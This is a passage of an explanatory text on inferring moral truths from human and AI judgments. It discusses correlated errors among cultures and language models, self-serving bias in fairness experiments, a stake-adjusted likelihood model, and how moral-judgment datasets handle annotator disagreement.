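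A learner has the narrower question of whether agreement that an act is wrong makes it more likely that the act *is* wrong. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* points out that historical convergence in moral views supports realism only if it came about for rational reasons. If a conquering army imposed its moral code on its neighbours, the resulting agreement would be evidence of the army's strength. Agreement among people who started from different views, heard one another's arguments and had nothing to gain from changing their minds would be better evidence that the shared view is true.

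The history of a shared view can show how many independent opinions lie behind it. White people in the American South were more willing than those in the North to accept violence in response to an insult, and the psychologists Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett traced this to settlers whose ancestors had herded animals in places such as Scotland, where a reputation for violence deterred thieves. If they are right, millions of people may have inherited one solution to cattle theft, and it would be a mistake to count them as millions of independent judges. The inherited view could still be correct, but the number of people who hold it would be weak evidence that it is.

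### Are distant cultures independent?

Asking people in other societies is one way to avoid a society's shared errors, but societies also copy one another and descend from common ancestors. Anthropologists call this *Galton's problem*, after Francis Galton. *Parasites and politics* reports his view that customs with a common source are duplicates of the original.

Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson (2023), in *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations*, measured the size of the problem. Geographical closeness and shared cultural ancestry often explained more than half of the differences between nations in values and economic development. Tonga and Tuvalu, for instance, are more than 1,500 kilometres apart but inherited similar customs from the same Polynesian population. The researchers also reanalysed 12 published correlations between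 national characteristics, and half were compatible with no association after they controlled for geography and ancestry.

The Moral Machine's country data have a similar structure. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the countries fall into three large clusters. If the average correlation between countries' errors were 0.2, the 137 countries in the voting study described earlier would provide less evidence than five independent ones. Nobody has measured that correlation, though. Similar values don't prove shared errors, since two countries may agree because both are right.

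In the blog post *Choose*, Hanson argues that people don't treat their own culture as one source among many. Children copy the morality of the adults around them, and seldom become much less certain of it when they later learn about other cultures. A Bayesian would reach the same conclusion whatever order the evidence came in. One reader replied that knowing about other cultures needn't make us uncertain, any more than knowing about Aztec science should make us doubt modern science. The reply is fair if we have another reason to think our culture judges better, such as a record of open debate. Without such a reason, a learner shouldn't give a culture extra weight just because the learner's designers grew up in it.

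Sampling unrelated cultures would reduce errors that come from a particular religion or economy, but it would not remove those that come from human nature, such as any undue favouritism towards relatives that we all evolved to have.

### Are AI models independent judges?

Developers increasingly use language models to check one another's work, and a learner could also ask several models for moral verdicts. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) lists reasons to expect the models to give similar answers, including that they are trained on overlapping web text and by similar methods.

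Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. The majority answer of 100 people counted as correct. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected for independent models with the same accuracy.

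Choosing models from different companies didn't eliminate shared errors. Each of the three pairs with the most similar errors combined models from different companies, and a panel of the best model from each of the seven families was worth only 1.93 independent judges. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike. More capable models may not help either, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors.

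Kohli estimates that panels of ten people were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges. But this test treats the majority's answer as the truth, so it can't detect errors that most people share, which are the errors a learner most needs to find on moral questions.

Evidence about moral verdicts supports the same conclusion, but less directly. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, gave 500 moral questions to people and to leading models from three companies. The models agreed with one another 91% of the time, and the people 88%. When explaining why an act was wrong, two models also chose more similar principles, with an average overlap of 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.42 for two people. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) found that models' ten most common values made up 82% of all the values they mentioned in explaining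 their moral judgments, while people's ten most common made up only 35%.

None of this proves that the models share moral errors, because they could agree by being right. But they learned from human writing, so when they agree with people, they may just be repeating what they learned. *Agentic Large Language Models* adds that models often give almost the same answer every time to dilemmas that divide people. A learner that counted each answer as independent evidence could mistake human disagreement for consensus.

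Researchers can detect some shared errors without an answer key. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tests 15 models on pairs of opposite claims, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If two models accept both claims, both are wrong about whichever claim is false. Counting these cases gives a minimum rate of shared error. A learner could do the same with human judgments of "Ann may break her promise" and "Ann may not break her promise", provided that exactly one of them is true.

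The test misses any case where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because they look the same as two models that are right. Gorbett and colleagues found many such cases when they trained simple programs to read the models' internal activity and judge both claims in each pair. The programs seldom contradicted themselves, so the test caught few of their shared errors.

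## How does self-interest distort moral judgment?

Self-interest is a common cause of error in moral judgment, and we can usually predict its direction, because people tend to judge things more favorably when they benefit from them. In experiments, even a role assigned at random changes what people think is fair. A learner can correct for this if its data come from people with different stakes in a question, but not if everyone who answers has the same stake, as with questions about animals or future generations.

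### How people come to believe what suits them

*Motivated reasoning* is reasoning that leads people towards a conclusion they want, usually without their noticing. *Motivated Moral Reasoning* (Ditto, Pizarro and Tannenbaum, 2013) describes two ways it can change a moral judgment. First, it can affect how far we hold someone responsible. Tom, who will have more to carry if Ann stays away, may decide that she could easily have found the money elsewhere. Second, it can affect which principle we apply. Tom may stress the importance of keeping promises on Friday, but the importance of paying the rent when the rent is his own.

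Konow (2000), in *Fair Shares*, models this as a compromise. Someone is dividing money with another person. Call the amount they take y, the amount they believe is fair f, and the amount they would think fair if they had no stake h. They try to maximise

value of y − discomfort from (y − f) − discomfort from (f − h)

People feel discomfort when they take more than they believe is fair, and also when they talk themselves into a convenient belief. The best compromise is often to take a little too much and believe that the fair amount was slightly less than what they took. Their belief about fairness therefore shifts towards their own interest, and shifts further when excuses are easy to find.

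The model also implies that people who are more troubled by unfairness will take less but deceive themselves more. A learner therefore can't assume that conscientious people's moral judgments are unbiased.

### What is a fair settlement?

In 1993, George Loewenstein, Linda Babcock and colleagues gave 160 students the same file about a road accident in Texas. An injured motorcyclist was suing a driver for $100,000, and the evidence was ambiguous. They randomly assigned each student the role of plaintiff or defendant. Before negotiating, the students guessed what a judge had awarded and said what a neutral third party would consider a fair settlement.

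*Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers’ Judgmental Biases in Client Representation* (Stark and Milyavsky, 2019) reports the results of an experiment in which students were randomly assigned to be plaintiffs or defendants. The plaintiffs' idea of a fair settlement was on average $17,709 higher than the defendants', a gap of more than half the actual award of $30,560. Their guesses about the award were also higher, by $14,527. Students remembered more arguments for their own side. Because the sides were assigned at random, the gap can't be due to plaintiffs and defendants having had different values to begin with.

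Stark and Milyavsky repeated the experiment with 468 law students, who acted as the parties' lawyers, and raised all the sums by half. The gap in views of fairness was 0.49 standard deviations, close to the original 0.53, so the result held up well. Half of the students first had to list the weaknesses in their own case.

| | Gap in predicted award | Gap in fair settlement |
|---|---|---|
| No list | $8,172 | $16,351 |
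| Listed weaknesses first | −$3,065 | $15,684 |

Listing weaknesses eliminated the bias in predictions (the −$3,065 is not significantly different from zero) but barely changed the bias in judgments of fairness. So a learner that corrects its judges' factual beliefs may still get biased moral judgments from them.

More information can make judgments of fairness more biased. Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric interpretations of fairness*, studied simulated pay negotiations in which failure to agree led to a costly strike. Negotiators' views of what was fair favoured their own side, and the more biased they were, the longer the strikes lasted. Background information about the dispute increased the bias, perhaps because it gave each side more facts to choose from.

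*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) also reviews a study of real negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania, which found a similar bias. *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) notes that the study was not an experiment and that the negotiators may have been speaking strategically instead of giving their honest opinions.

Opposing sides can be biased by different amounts. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, describe an experiment by Messick and Sentis in which one person worked for seven hours and received $25, while another worked for ten. People thought the ten-hour worker should get $35.24 if they were that worker, but $30.29 if they were the seven-hour worker. At the same hourly rate, the ten-hour worker would have received $35.71. If that is the right standard, the people who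 worked longer were almost exactly right, and the average of the two answers is too low.

### Fair shares and convenient ignorance

Konow tested his model on 360 students, some of whom prepared letters for mailing. In one version, both members of a pair did the same amount of work, but one earned more per letter for no reason. One member, the "dictator", then divided the pair's joint earnings. In other pairs, a third person divided the earnings for a fixed fee.

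| Who divided the money | Average share for the person with the higher rate |
|---|---|
| Uninvolved third parties | 50.8% |
| Dictators, who had the higher rate themselves | 59.2% |
| The same dictators, dividing money between two strangers | 55.8% |

The last row matters most for a learner, because these dictators no longer had anything to gain but still favoured the stranger in the position they had just held. One wrote of having believed "that I was getting more money for a reason". Some may have wanted to look consistent, since about half of those who had divided unfairly repeated their earlier choice exactly. The bias was also far from universal, as 45% of Konow's dictators took only their fair share.

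People can also protect a comfortable view by not finding out the facts. In a 2007 experiment by Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Xi Kuang, some dictators chose either $6 for themselves and $1 for a partner, or $5 each. About three quarters chose the equal split. Other dictators knew their own payoffs but not their partner's, which they could reveal at no cost by clicking a button. About 44% didn't click. When the payoffs were the same as in the original choice, only 38% of these dictators chose the equal split. *Do I Really Want to Know?* describes a later experiment in which people again avoided such information and, like Konow, explains this as an attempt to avoid inner conflict.

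Learning the facts may not correct a person's moral judgment. Someone who doesn't know how a practice affects its victims may have preferred not to know, and may respond to the facts by looking for another excuse.

### The historical record

Beckstead argues by induction that we are probably making serious moral mistakes similar to those of the past. People were badly wrong about how to treat women, children, enslaved people, religious dissidents, animals and many others, even when they felt sure, and their errors were biased and correlated.

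Beckstead agrees that we probably make fewer moral mistakes than people in the past, who lacked information that we have, but doubts that we are the first generation to be mostly free of them. When science refutes an excuse such as "animals don't feel pain", people can find another. People can also fail to absorb the information available to them. Typical Americans think about 20% of the federal budget goes to foreign aid and would like it to be about 10%, but the real figure is under 1%.

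Another objection is that past errors were self-serving prejudices, which provide little evidence about more theoretical questions such as how much future generations matter. Beckstead replies that neglecting future people would fit the pattern of self-serving prejudice very well, because people alive today have power over a much larger group that can't defend its own interests.

Beckstead finds it so plausible that our ancestors made serious moral mistakes that he considers a theory less credible if it can't account for them. This may be a problem for theories that base morality on what people would want under ideal conditions, since our ancestors may then have made fewer mistakes by their own standards than we think. He believes philosophers make serious mistakes too. Aristotle defended slavery and Kant held appalling views about women, although John Stuart Mill saw through many of the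 prejudices of his time.

The argument identifies past errors by present-day standards, which may be wrong. But when two generations give opposite answers to the same question, at least one is mistaken, so the record is evidence of error whichever side we take. We can't calculate an error rate from it, because a list of failures leaves out what people got right, such as condemning murder and theft. A learner can still see from the record that many of the worst mistakes concerned people or animals who had little power to object, and that the people making these mistakes often benefited from them.

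Some biases may also have gone unnoticed. Moral biases are harder to detect than prediction errors, so Beckstead thinks we have probably found a smaller proportion of them. He compares this to looking for large and small pellets that a child has dropped on a carpet. Even if we have found mostly large ones, we should expect many small ones to be left.

### Is a convenient judgment a mistaken one?

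Self-interest alone is not enough reason to distrust a moral judgment. Enslaved people who condemned slavery had an interest in condemning it, and they were right. Hanson points out that any moral intuition that survived biological or cultural competition probably helped someone. If that were enough to discredit an intuition, we would have to reject almost every one we have.

Hanson thinks the better warning sign is self-deception. Slaveholders said they were protecting enslaved people, who they claimed would be unable to manage freedom. Even if the slaveholders sincerely believed this, the judgment mainly served their own interests. One way to test such a claim is to look at cases where its stated purpose conflicts with the interests of the person making it. Several American slave states made it illegal to teach enslaved people to read, which is hard to reconcile with a concern that they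 couldn't look after themselves.

Hanson supports this standard mainly by showing that philosophers of different schools accept something like it. He also cites evidence that people overestimate their own generosity but accurately predict other people's. Other evidence he cites shows that when people can reward helpers for either effort or results, they tend to choose whichever costs them less.

A learner then has to determine whether a judgment would have been different if the judge's interests had been different. The accident experiments reveal this by assigning roles at random, and a likelihood can include the effect of the judge's interests.

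### Adding stakes to the likelihood

The Boltzmann model has no term for what a judge stands to gain from an answer. We can add one:

P("wrong") = logistic(βΔ + γs)

Here Δ is how wrong the act is (ΔV in the earlier formula), and s is the judge's stake, which is positive if the judge gains from condemning the act and negative if the judge gains from accepting it. The number γ measures how strongly stakes influence verdicts. Suppose an act is wrong, with βΔ = 2.

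| Judges | βΔ | γs | Total | Share who say "wrong" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit from the act | 2 | −3 | −1 | 27% |
| Have no stake | 2 | 0 | 2 | 88% |
| Suffer from the act | 2 | 3 | 5 | 99.3% |

A learner that hears only from people who benefit from an act, and ignores their stake in it, concludes that the act is acceptable. Hearing from more such people only makes the learner more confident.

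If the learner also hears from people with the opposite stake, it can convert both percentages back into log-odds, −1 and 5, and average them. The effects of the two stakes cancel, leaving the correct value of 2. Averaging the percentages instead gives 63%, or log-odds of only 0.54, because the condemnation rate among those who suffer is already near 100% and can't rise much further. The method also needs many judges. In a sample of 100 people who suffer from the act, there is about an even chance that all of them condemn it, which would make the log-odds infinite.

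The calculation can change the earlier conclusion about slavery. Suppose the 90% approval came only from free people, and 99% of enslaved people, when asked, say slavery is wrong. The two groups' log-odds are −2.2 and 4.6, which average 1.2, so the learner concludes that slavery is wrong.

But this assumes that the enslaved and the free had equal and opposite stakes, when the enslaved had far more at stake than anyone else. If their stake is three times as large, the learner discounts their verdicts more heavily and its estimate of βΔ falls to −0.5, which implies that slavery is acceptable. The estimate becomes negative once the stake of the enslaved is a little over twice that of the free.

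A learner that treats a larger stake only as a sign of greater bias has a serious flaw, because it will tend to discount victims most when they have the most to complain about. A practice that does terrible harm gives its victims an enormous stake in ending it, and that harm is also the main reason the practice is wrong.

### Interest or insight?

The people a practice affects may also know the most about it, so we might expect an enslaved person's judgment of slavery to be *more* sensitive to the truth than a free person's. In the model, this would mean a higher β for enslaved people.

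The trouble is that greater knowledge and greater bias can produce the same verdicts. The log-odds of −1 and 5 in the table fit at least three explanations:

| Explanation | Log-odds without bias | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Both groups are equally biased, in opposite directions | 2 | Wrong |
| Only those who benefit are biased, and those who suffer know more | −1 + bias for one group, 5 for the other | Wrong, if the bias is greater than 1 |
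| Only those who suffer are biased | −1 | Not wrong |

The learner needs other evidence to choose between these explanations. It could ask the people affected about a similar case in which they have nothing to gain. If people who escaped slavery in one country are just as certain that slavery is wrong in another, self-interest is a less likely explanation for their judgment, although sympathy for people like themselves may still influence them.

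It could also treat them as witnesses, who would describe what the practice is like so that people without a stake could judge it. Witnesses can exaggerate too, but others can check a claim about beatings or separated families in ways they can't check a claim about wrongness. The drawback is that the learner would lose any *moral* insight, beyond knowledge of the facts, that comes from having lived through something.

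### Which remedies work?

Impartial spectators in Konow's experiment split the money almost equally when both people had done the same work, and in proportion to the work when one had done more. On average they gave one member of each pair 49.4% of the money for 49.1% of the work, whereas dictators who had done 51.6% of the work took 64.4%. But the spectators had never had a stake in the outcome, which is true of few people judging a practice on which their whole society depends. Konow's dictators also show that someone who used to have a stake may remain biased after losing it.

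Hiding people's roles is another option. Autor describes a 1995 experiment by Babcock, Loewenstein and two colleagues in which some participants learned whether they were the plaintiff or the defendant before reading the accident file, and others learned only after judging what was fair. Konow reports that those who learned their role late were more likely to settle and to agree about what was fair.

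Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated this experiment in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*. Knowing one's role early again made settlement less likely, but the effect was much smaller, and a Bayesian analysis favoured the hypothesis of no effect. They still consider the replication successful because the results were in the same direction. It seems safer to conclude that the bias about fairness is well established but the benefit of hiding roles is uncertain.

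We can't hide from people whether they are free or enslaved, and asking them to *imagine* being neutral doesn't seem to be enough. The students in 1993 had to say what was fair from a neutral person's point of view, and their answers were still more than $17,000 apart.

Babcock and colleagues found that telling people about the bias had no effect, because they expected their opponents to be biased but not themselves. Having people list the weaknesses in their own case was more effective. Among 98 business students, it reduced the gap between the two sides' predicted awards from $21,783 to $4,676 and the share of pairs who failed to settle from 35% to 4%. As the later study showed, though, better predictions needn't mean fairer judgments. Paying people to be accurate may not help either. Stark and Milyavsky cite an experiment in which a €100 reward didn't reduce the bias in participants' predictions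 of a court's ruling.

A learner could also give less weight to judges with a stake in the outcome, but their verdicts would still be biased in the same direction, and a larger sample would restore the learner's confidence in the biased answer. Excluding these judges altogether, as Rawls's rule does, would discard the verdicts of the enslaved as well as those of the slaveholders. It is better to keep both groups and estimate how far each one's stake shifts its verdicts.

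### When one side cannot answer

That estimate depends on comparing people whose stakes differ, but on some questions nearly everyone who can answer has a similar stake. In *Confessions of a Motivated Reasoner*, the philosopher Josh May recalls that he wanted to go on eating meat. His fellow ethicists wouldn't have accepted liking steak as a reason, so he made up better ones. This is only one person's recollection, but psychologists found something similar in a 2012 study by Brock Bastian and colleagues. Meat eaters attributed less of a mind to an animal when they read that it would be slaughtered for food than when they read that it would go on grazing. An animal's fate has no bearing on how much it can think or feel, so at least one of the ratings must be mistaken.

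A learner can't ask the animals whether eating meat is wrong. It could compare meat eaters with vegetarians, who have less to lose if eating meat is wrong, but many vegetarians gave up meat because they thought eating it was wrong, so their judgment explains their smaller stake. The accident experiments avoided this problem by assigning roles at random.

Suppose 27% of meat eaters say a way of farming animals is wrong, and the designers think self-interest shifts the log-odds of that verdict by between 0 and −3. Then βΔ lies between −1, which would make the practice acceptable, and 2, which would make it wrong. A million more verdicts from meat eaters would not narrow this range, so the learner should remain unsure. The same is true of questions about future people, because everyone who can answer them is alive now.

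Designers could try to narrow the range by measuring γ in disputes between people, where both sides can answer, and assuming it is the same for animals. They would also have to measure the meat eaters' stake on the same scale. Even then, the estimate might be too low, because animals and future people never get to argue back. Thompson and Loewenstein found that negotiators' bias was smaller after they bargained than before.

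## Is disagreement among annotators error or legitimate variation?

Suppose 100 people judge Ann's case. Sixty say she would be wrong to break her promise, and forty say she wouldn't. The forty may have made mistakes, or their values may differ from those of the sixty. Asking everyone a second time shows how much of the split is noise, but we can't use it to distinguish a stable bias from a stable value, because people repeat both. Other evidence, such as people's reasons or their reactions to new facts, sometimes helps. A learner also has to assume something about whether the question has a single right answer.

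### What a 60/40 split can mean

At least three explanations predict the same split, and two of them also predict the same answers when everyone judges the case again.

| Explanation | First answers | Share who repeat their answer |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone is 60% accurate and errs afresh each time | 60/40 | 52% |
| Two groups have different values | 60/40 | 100% |
| Everyone has the same values, but forty people have a fixed bias | 60/40 | 100% |

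The 52% figure is the chance of answering "wrong" twice plus the chance of answering "not wrong" twice, or 0.6² + 0.4². It would be the same if everyone were 40% accurate.

The explanations lead a learner to different conclusions. If each person is 60% accurate and errs independently, a margin of twenty verdicts multiplies the odds that Ann would be wrong by (0.6/0.4)²⁰, or about 3,300. If each group repeats a view its members all learned from one source, the hundred verdicts amount to one opinion on each side, and the odds barely change. If one group is biased, the learner should side with the other, but it must first identify the biased group.

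Real splits are usually a mixture of noise and stable differences. Let R be the share of people who repeat their answer, and R₀ the share who would repeat it if all the disagreement were noise. The stable part of the disagreement, as a share of the variance in the answers, is then

(R − R₀) / (1 − R₀)

In the kidney study described earlier, 63% of answers about one pair of patients favoured the same patient, and people gave their own usual answer 86% of the time. If that rate was the same for everybody, two answers from one person would match about 76% of the time. They would match 53% of the time if all the disagreement were noise, so about half of the disagreement was stable.

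People who remember their first answer may repeat it to be consistent, which makes noisy answers look stable. Researchers can reduce this problem by waiting longer before asking again or by mixing the question in with many others. But waiting longer will never distinguish the cases in the last two rows of the table.

### How the early datasets treated disagreement

Researchers built the first large datasets of moral judgments around 2020 to find out whether language models could predict what people think is right. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced ETHICS in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020) and designed it to avoid disagreement altogether. Paid workers wrote most of the examples, and the researchers steered them away from divisive topics such as mercy killing. For three of the dataset's five parts, including the one on everyday morality, five other workers then labelled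 each example, and the researchers kept it only if at least four of them agreed.

This filter is weaker than it looks. If the wider population is split 60/40 on an example, at least four of five randomly chosen workers will agree 42% of the time, and in about a fifth of those cases they will agree on the minority's answer. Few examples this divisive probably reached the filter, because the workers were trying to write clear ones. But the filter can't catch an error that nearly everyone shares. In the imaginary society where 90% approve of slavery, an example that treats slavery as acceptable would pass 92% of the time.

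ETHICS also includes longer stories from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues kept a story only if it had at least 100 votes and 95% of them agreed. The votes were upvotes on comments, so voters had already seen the judgment they were endorsing. A hundred votes may therefore represent far fewer independent opinions.

To test for cultural differences, the researchers had ten workers from India label each of the short test examples about everyday morality. The Indian majority matched the dataset's answer 93.9% of the time, and the researchers suspect that many of the mismatches came from unfamiliar idioms. This is encouraging, but it provides little evidence about contested questions because the examples had already been filtered for agreement.

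In *Scruples*, Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2020) took stories from the same forum but kept the whole distribution of votes. Of these votes, 54.4% blamed the other person and 29.8% blamed the story's author, while the rest blamed everybody, blamed nobody or asked for more information. Lourie and colleagues counted only comments that replied directly to the story, partly to make the judgments more independent.

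A prediction of 50% can mean an even chance that everyone will blame the author, or certainty that half of them will. Most programs output one probability, which is the same in both cases. Lourie and colleagues trained theirs to give a probability for each possible split of opinion, and it predicted the votes slightly better. Its output can show that a question is divisive, but not why people are divided.

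A second collection contains 10,000 pairs of actions, and five workers chose the less ethical action in each pair. Before workers could take part, a program scored their reliability by how well they agreed with other workers. Someone with unusual but careful moral views could have failed this test, and the researchers would then not have recorded their disagreement.

In *Social Chemistry 101*, Forbes, Hwang and colleagues (2020) collected rules of thumb such as "It is rude to run a blender at 5am". Workers labelled each rule in several ways, including how many people probably agree with it, from almost nobody to more than 90%. When they rated how good or bad an action was, they had to follow the rule's judgment instead of giving their own. So for most rules, the dataset contains one person's guess about how much people disagree, but no votes to check it against.

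*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) presented Delphi, a system trained on 1.7 million judgments, many of them adapted from these earlier datasets. Delphi gave a single answer to almost any moral question. For example, it called mowing the lawn late at night "rude". The researchers described Delphi as a model of what people think, not of what is right. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) replies that a description of people's moral views should include conflicting judgments, whereas Delphi gave verdicts. The criticism is fair, because the answer "rude" doesn't show how many people would disagree.

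| Dataset | Size | Judgments per item | Treatment of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Over 130,000 examples | 3 to 7, or at least 100 votes for Reddit stories | Removed most of it |
| Scruples (stories) | 32,766 stories, 626,714 judgments | Median of 8 | Kept every vote |
| Social Chemistry 101 | 292,000 rules | Usually 1, but 50 for each of 400 rules | Asked workers to estimate it |
| Delphi's training data | 1.7 million judgments | Inherited from other datasets | Gave users one answer |

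*Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar) reviewed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated the moral competence of language models. The early papers mostly used simple cases, while many recent ones use dilemmas in which values conflict. Some researchers now generate new dilemmas for each test, because models may have seen the published ones in training. But 52 of the 69 compared models' verdicts with a reference answer, often one given by a group of paid workers.

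### Assuming one true label

A learner can keep every vote and still assume that each question has one right answer. The Dawid–Skene model described earlier does this, and treats any vote that differs from the hidden answer as an error.

Skorski and Landowska (2025), in *Beyond Human Judgment*, used a version of this model to compare language models with people on more than 250,000 labels from three collections of texts. Annotators had marked which *moral foundations* each text expresses. These foundations are five broad concerns from a psychological theory: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For example, a post about heartbreak at seeing children separated from their families expresses care.

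The table's last column converts Skorski and Landowska's agreement scores into the percentage of the time two annotators gave the same answer about a foundation.

| Texts | Number | Annotators | Average labels per text | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 33,686 | 23, trained | 3.8 | 76% to 86% |
| News passages | 54,867 | 654, from the public | 1.3 | 67% to 72% |
| Reddit comments | 17,885 | 6, trained | 3.4 | 82% to 92% |

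Skorski and Landowska treated each language model as one more annotator and estimated its error rates. They made the weak assumption that annotators are right more often than wrong, which rules out the mirror-image solution in which every label is reversed. Averaged over the three collections, people missed 52.7% of the foundations that the method counted as present, while the language models missed 19.4%. But the models had more false alarms, at 16.1% compared with 10.1% for people. The models usually ranked in the top quarter of annotators, but on whether a Reddit comment had any moral content, the three main models had balanced accuracies of 62%, 68% and 74%, while people averaged 75%.

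Some of the human misses were plainly errors. No annotator found any moral content in a comment that called someone's behaviour "immoral and extremely disrespectful". But the language model Claude Sonnet 4 marked all five foundations in the same comment. It included sanctity on the grounds that the writer treats a therapist's duty of confidentiality as sacred, which a careful reader could reject. If some annotators count only explicit moral language and others also count hints, the Dawid–Skene model has to treat one standard as mistaken, although both may be sensible ways to read the instructions.

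Another weakness of the news passages is that they averaged 1.3 labels each, so at least two thirds of them had only one annotator and no second answer to compare.

Skorski and Landowska's results are about recognising moral language, not about judging correctly. Someone can see that a speech appeals to loyalty without knowing whether the loyalty is deserved. A learner that applied the same method to the question about Ann would have to assume that the question has one correct answer and that whichever group disagrees with it is mistaken.

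### Predicting each person

Other researchers preserve the disagreement by predicting each annotator's answer. In *Dealing with Disagreements* (2022), Aida Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues trained a single neural network with a separate output for each annotator. On seven classification tasks, it predicted the majority's answer at least as well as networks trained only on majority answers. It could also estimate how much the annotators would disagree.

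In *Jury Learning* (2022), Mitchell Gordon and colleagues built a system that predicts each annotator's answer, and tested it on offensive online comments. The user chooses a jury, for instance one with more members of the groups that online abuse usually targets, and the system predicts how those jurors would vote. When practitioners chose the juries, their choices changed 14% of the classifications.

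*Towards Explaining Subjective Ground of Individuals on Social Media* (2022) takes a similar approach to moral judgments, using people's own comments to help predict how each of 30 very active members of the Reddit forum would judge a story. The researchers also wanted to show which moral rules each person was relying on. But most stories in Social Chemistry 101 came with rules that supported only one side, so the researchers had to write opposite versions of some rules to represent the other side.

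This approach doesn't assume an answer to whether there are moral facts. A program might predict perfectly that Tom will condemn Ann without showing whether he is right, biased or just from a family that takes promises seriously. Whoever chooses a jury still faces the difficult moral question, because the choice of members can decide the verdict. A jury with seven members who think like the sixty and five who think like the forty condemns Ann. Replacing two of the seven with people who think like the forty reverses the verdict.

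To predict individuals or groups, a learner must also know who gave each answer. With only the totals, it can tell that people are split 60/40 but not whether the same people are on the same side each time. The public version of Social Chemistry 101 leaves out the annotators' demographic details, so these had to be requested from the dataset's creators for *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025).

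*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* tests whether language models reproduce the whole distribution of human verdicts. Its dataset has 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum, with about 32 human judgments per dilemma (51,776 in total). Because language models may have memorised the original posts, the researchers had a model rewrite each one and kept only the 7.2% that the model no longer recognised as coming from the forum.

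They then asked each of ten language models about every dilemma as many times as there were human judgments, and compared the models' share of "acceptable" answers with the human share. The best single models differed from people by an average of 25 percentage points, which is the gap when 60% of people find an act acceptable and a model answers "acceptable" 85% of the time. Combining the answers of several models reduced the average difference to 22 points. All the models matched human judgments well when people largely agreed and much worse when people were divided. On the most divisive dilemmas, even the best models often gave the same answer nearly every time.

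The researchers reduced the difference to 8 points by giving the model a different set of values for each answer, sampled from the values people had mentioned in dilemmas on similar topics. On 300 new dilemmas, the same method reduced it from 24 points to 11.

A model can match the distribution of human answers without understanding the disagreement. A program that flipped a weighted coin and called Ann's act acceptable 40% of the time would match her hundred judges. If asked twice, it would also contradict itself 48% of the time, like the noisy annotators in the first row of the opening table, even if every human judge had a settled view. The measure shows how well a model describes a population's answers, but a value learner would still need an error model to draw a moral conclusion from them.

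### Can other evidence tell bias from value?

Retesting can't distinguish a stable bias from a stable value, so a learner needs other evidence. Four kinds may help, though none is decisive.

| Evidence | What it may reveal | What could mislead the learner |
|---|---|---|
| Answers change after people learn a fact | The disagreement was partly about the facts | Another missing fact could change them back |
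| Answers converge once the story is more detailed | People had imagined different cases | The new details may make it an easier question |
| People's reasons misstate the story | They made a mistake | They may have invented the reasons afterwards |
| Answers depend on people's stakes or culture | They have a bias, or different values or knowledge | The same pattern fits all of these |

Suppose the learner tells all hundred judges that the friend has two extra helpers, and the split changes from 60/40 to 20/80. At least forty people have changed their minds, so much of the original disagreement came from ignorance. If the split stays at 60/40, the cause may be different values or a bias that facts don't correct. In the accident experiments, when people listed the weaknesses in their own case, their predictions became fairer, but their views of a fair settlement barely changed.

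Annotators may disagree because a case is underspecified. The story leaves out whether Ann would warn her friend before Saturday. Perhaps sixty judges imagined that she would stay silent and forty imagined that she would call. The learner could test this by writing out both versions and asking about each. If 95% answer "wrong" when Ann stays silent and only 5% do when she calls, hardly anyone disagrees about either act. The original answers were correct judgments of two different cases, and a learner that counted the minority's answers as errors would underestimate how reliable people are.

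Datasets deal with missing context in different ways. ETHICS labels "I broke into a building" as wrong, assuming normal circumstances, although a firefighter might have a good reason to do it. Scruples lets people ask for more information, but only 2.1% of the votes were requests for it. Snoswell and colleagues found only three papers that tested whether language models can recognise when they need more information.

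In one dilemma from *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, a parent of two asks whether it is acceptable to refuse to pay for a brother's graduate school. One person answers that the parent owes more to the children, and another answers that "Family comes first". Both have understood the story and agree that family matters, but they disagree about which relatives come first, so this looks more like a difference in values than a mistake. If somebody had condemned the parent for refusing to pay for a *child's* education, they would have misread the story, and the learner could safely count their judgment as an error.

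The reasons people give for a moral judgment are weaker evidence when they have a motive to deceive themselves. The philosopher Josh May wanted to keep eating meat, and he had respectable reasons for his view. A learner that read those reasons would have found no sign that they came after his wish to keep eating meat.

If most of the forty often break promises themselves, self-interest is a plausible explanation for their leniency. But they may also know more than the sixty about needing money at short notice. A correlation between people's judgments and what they stand to gain or lose could reflect bias, knowledge or both, as it could with enslaved people's judgments of slavery.

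Cultural differences are just as hard to interpret. Forbes and colleagues analysed the 400 rules that 50 workers had each labelled. Women, people in cities, and workers from states that tended to vote Democratic estimated that more people would agree with the judgments in the rules. These relationships were all small, and they concern what workers thought *other people* believed. Workers were meant to base their ratings of how good or bad an action was on the rule, so even large differences in those ratings would not have shown that the groups had different morals. Most of the 137 workers were also alike in some important respects, since 89% were white and 94% had lived in the United States for at least ten years.

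Several kinds of evidence are more informative together. If the forty know the same facts as the sixty, have imagined the same case, gain nothing from their answer and can explain it without distorting the story, a learner has much less reason to call them biased. They could still be wrong in a way none of these tests detects.

### One right answer or several?

What a learner should conclude about the remaining disagreement depends on whether Ann's case has a single right answer.

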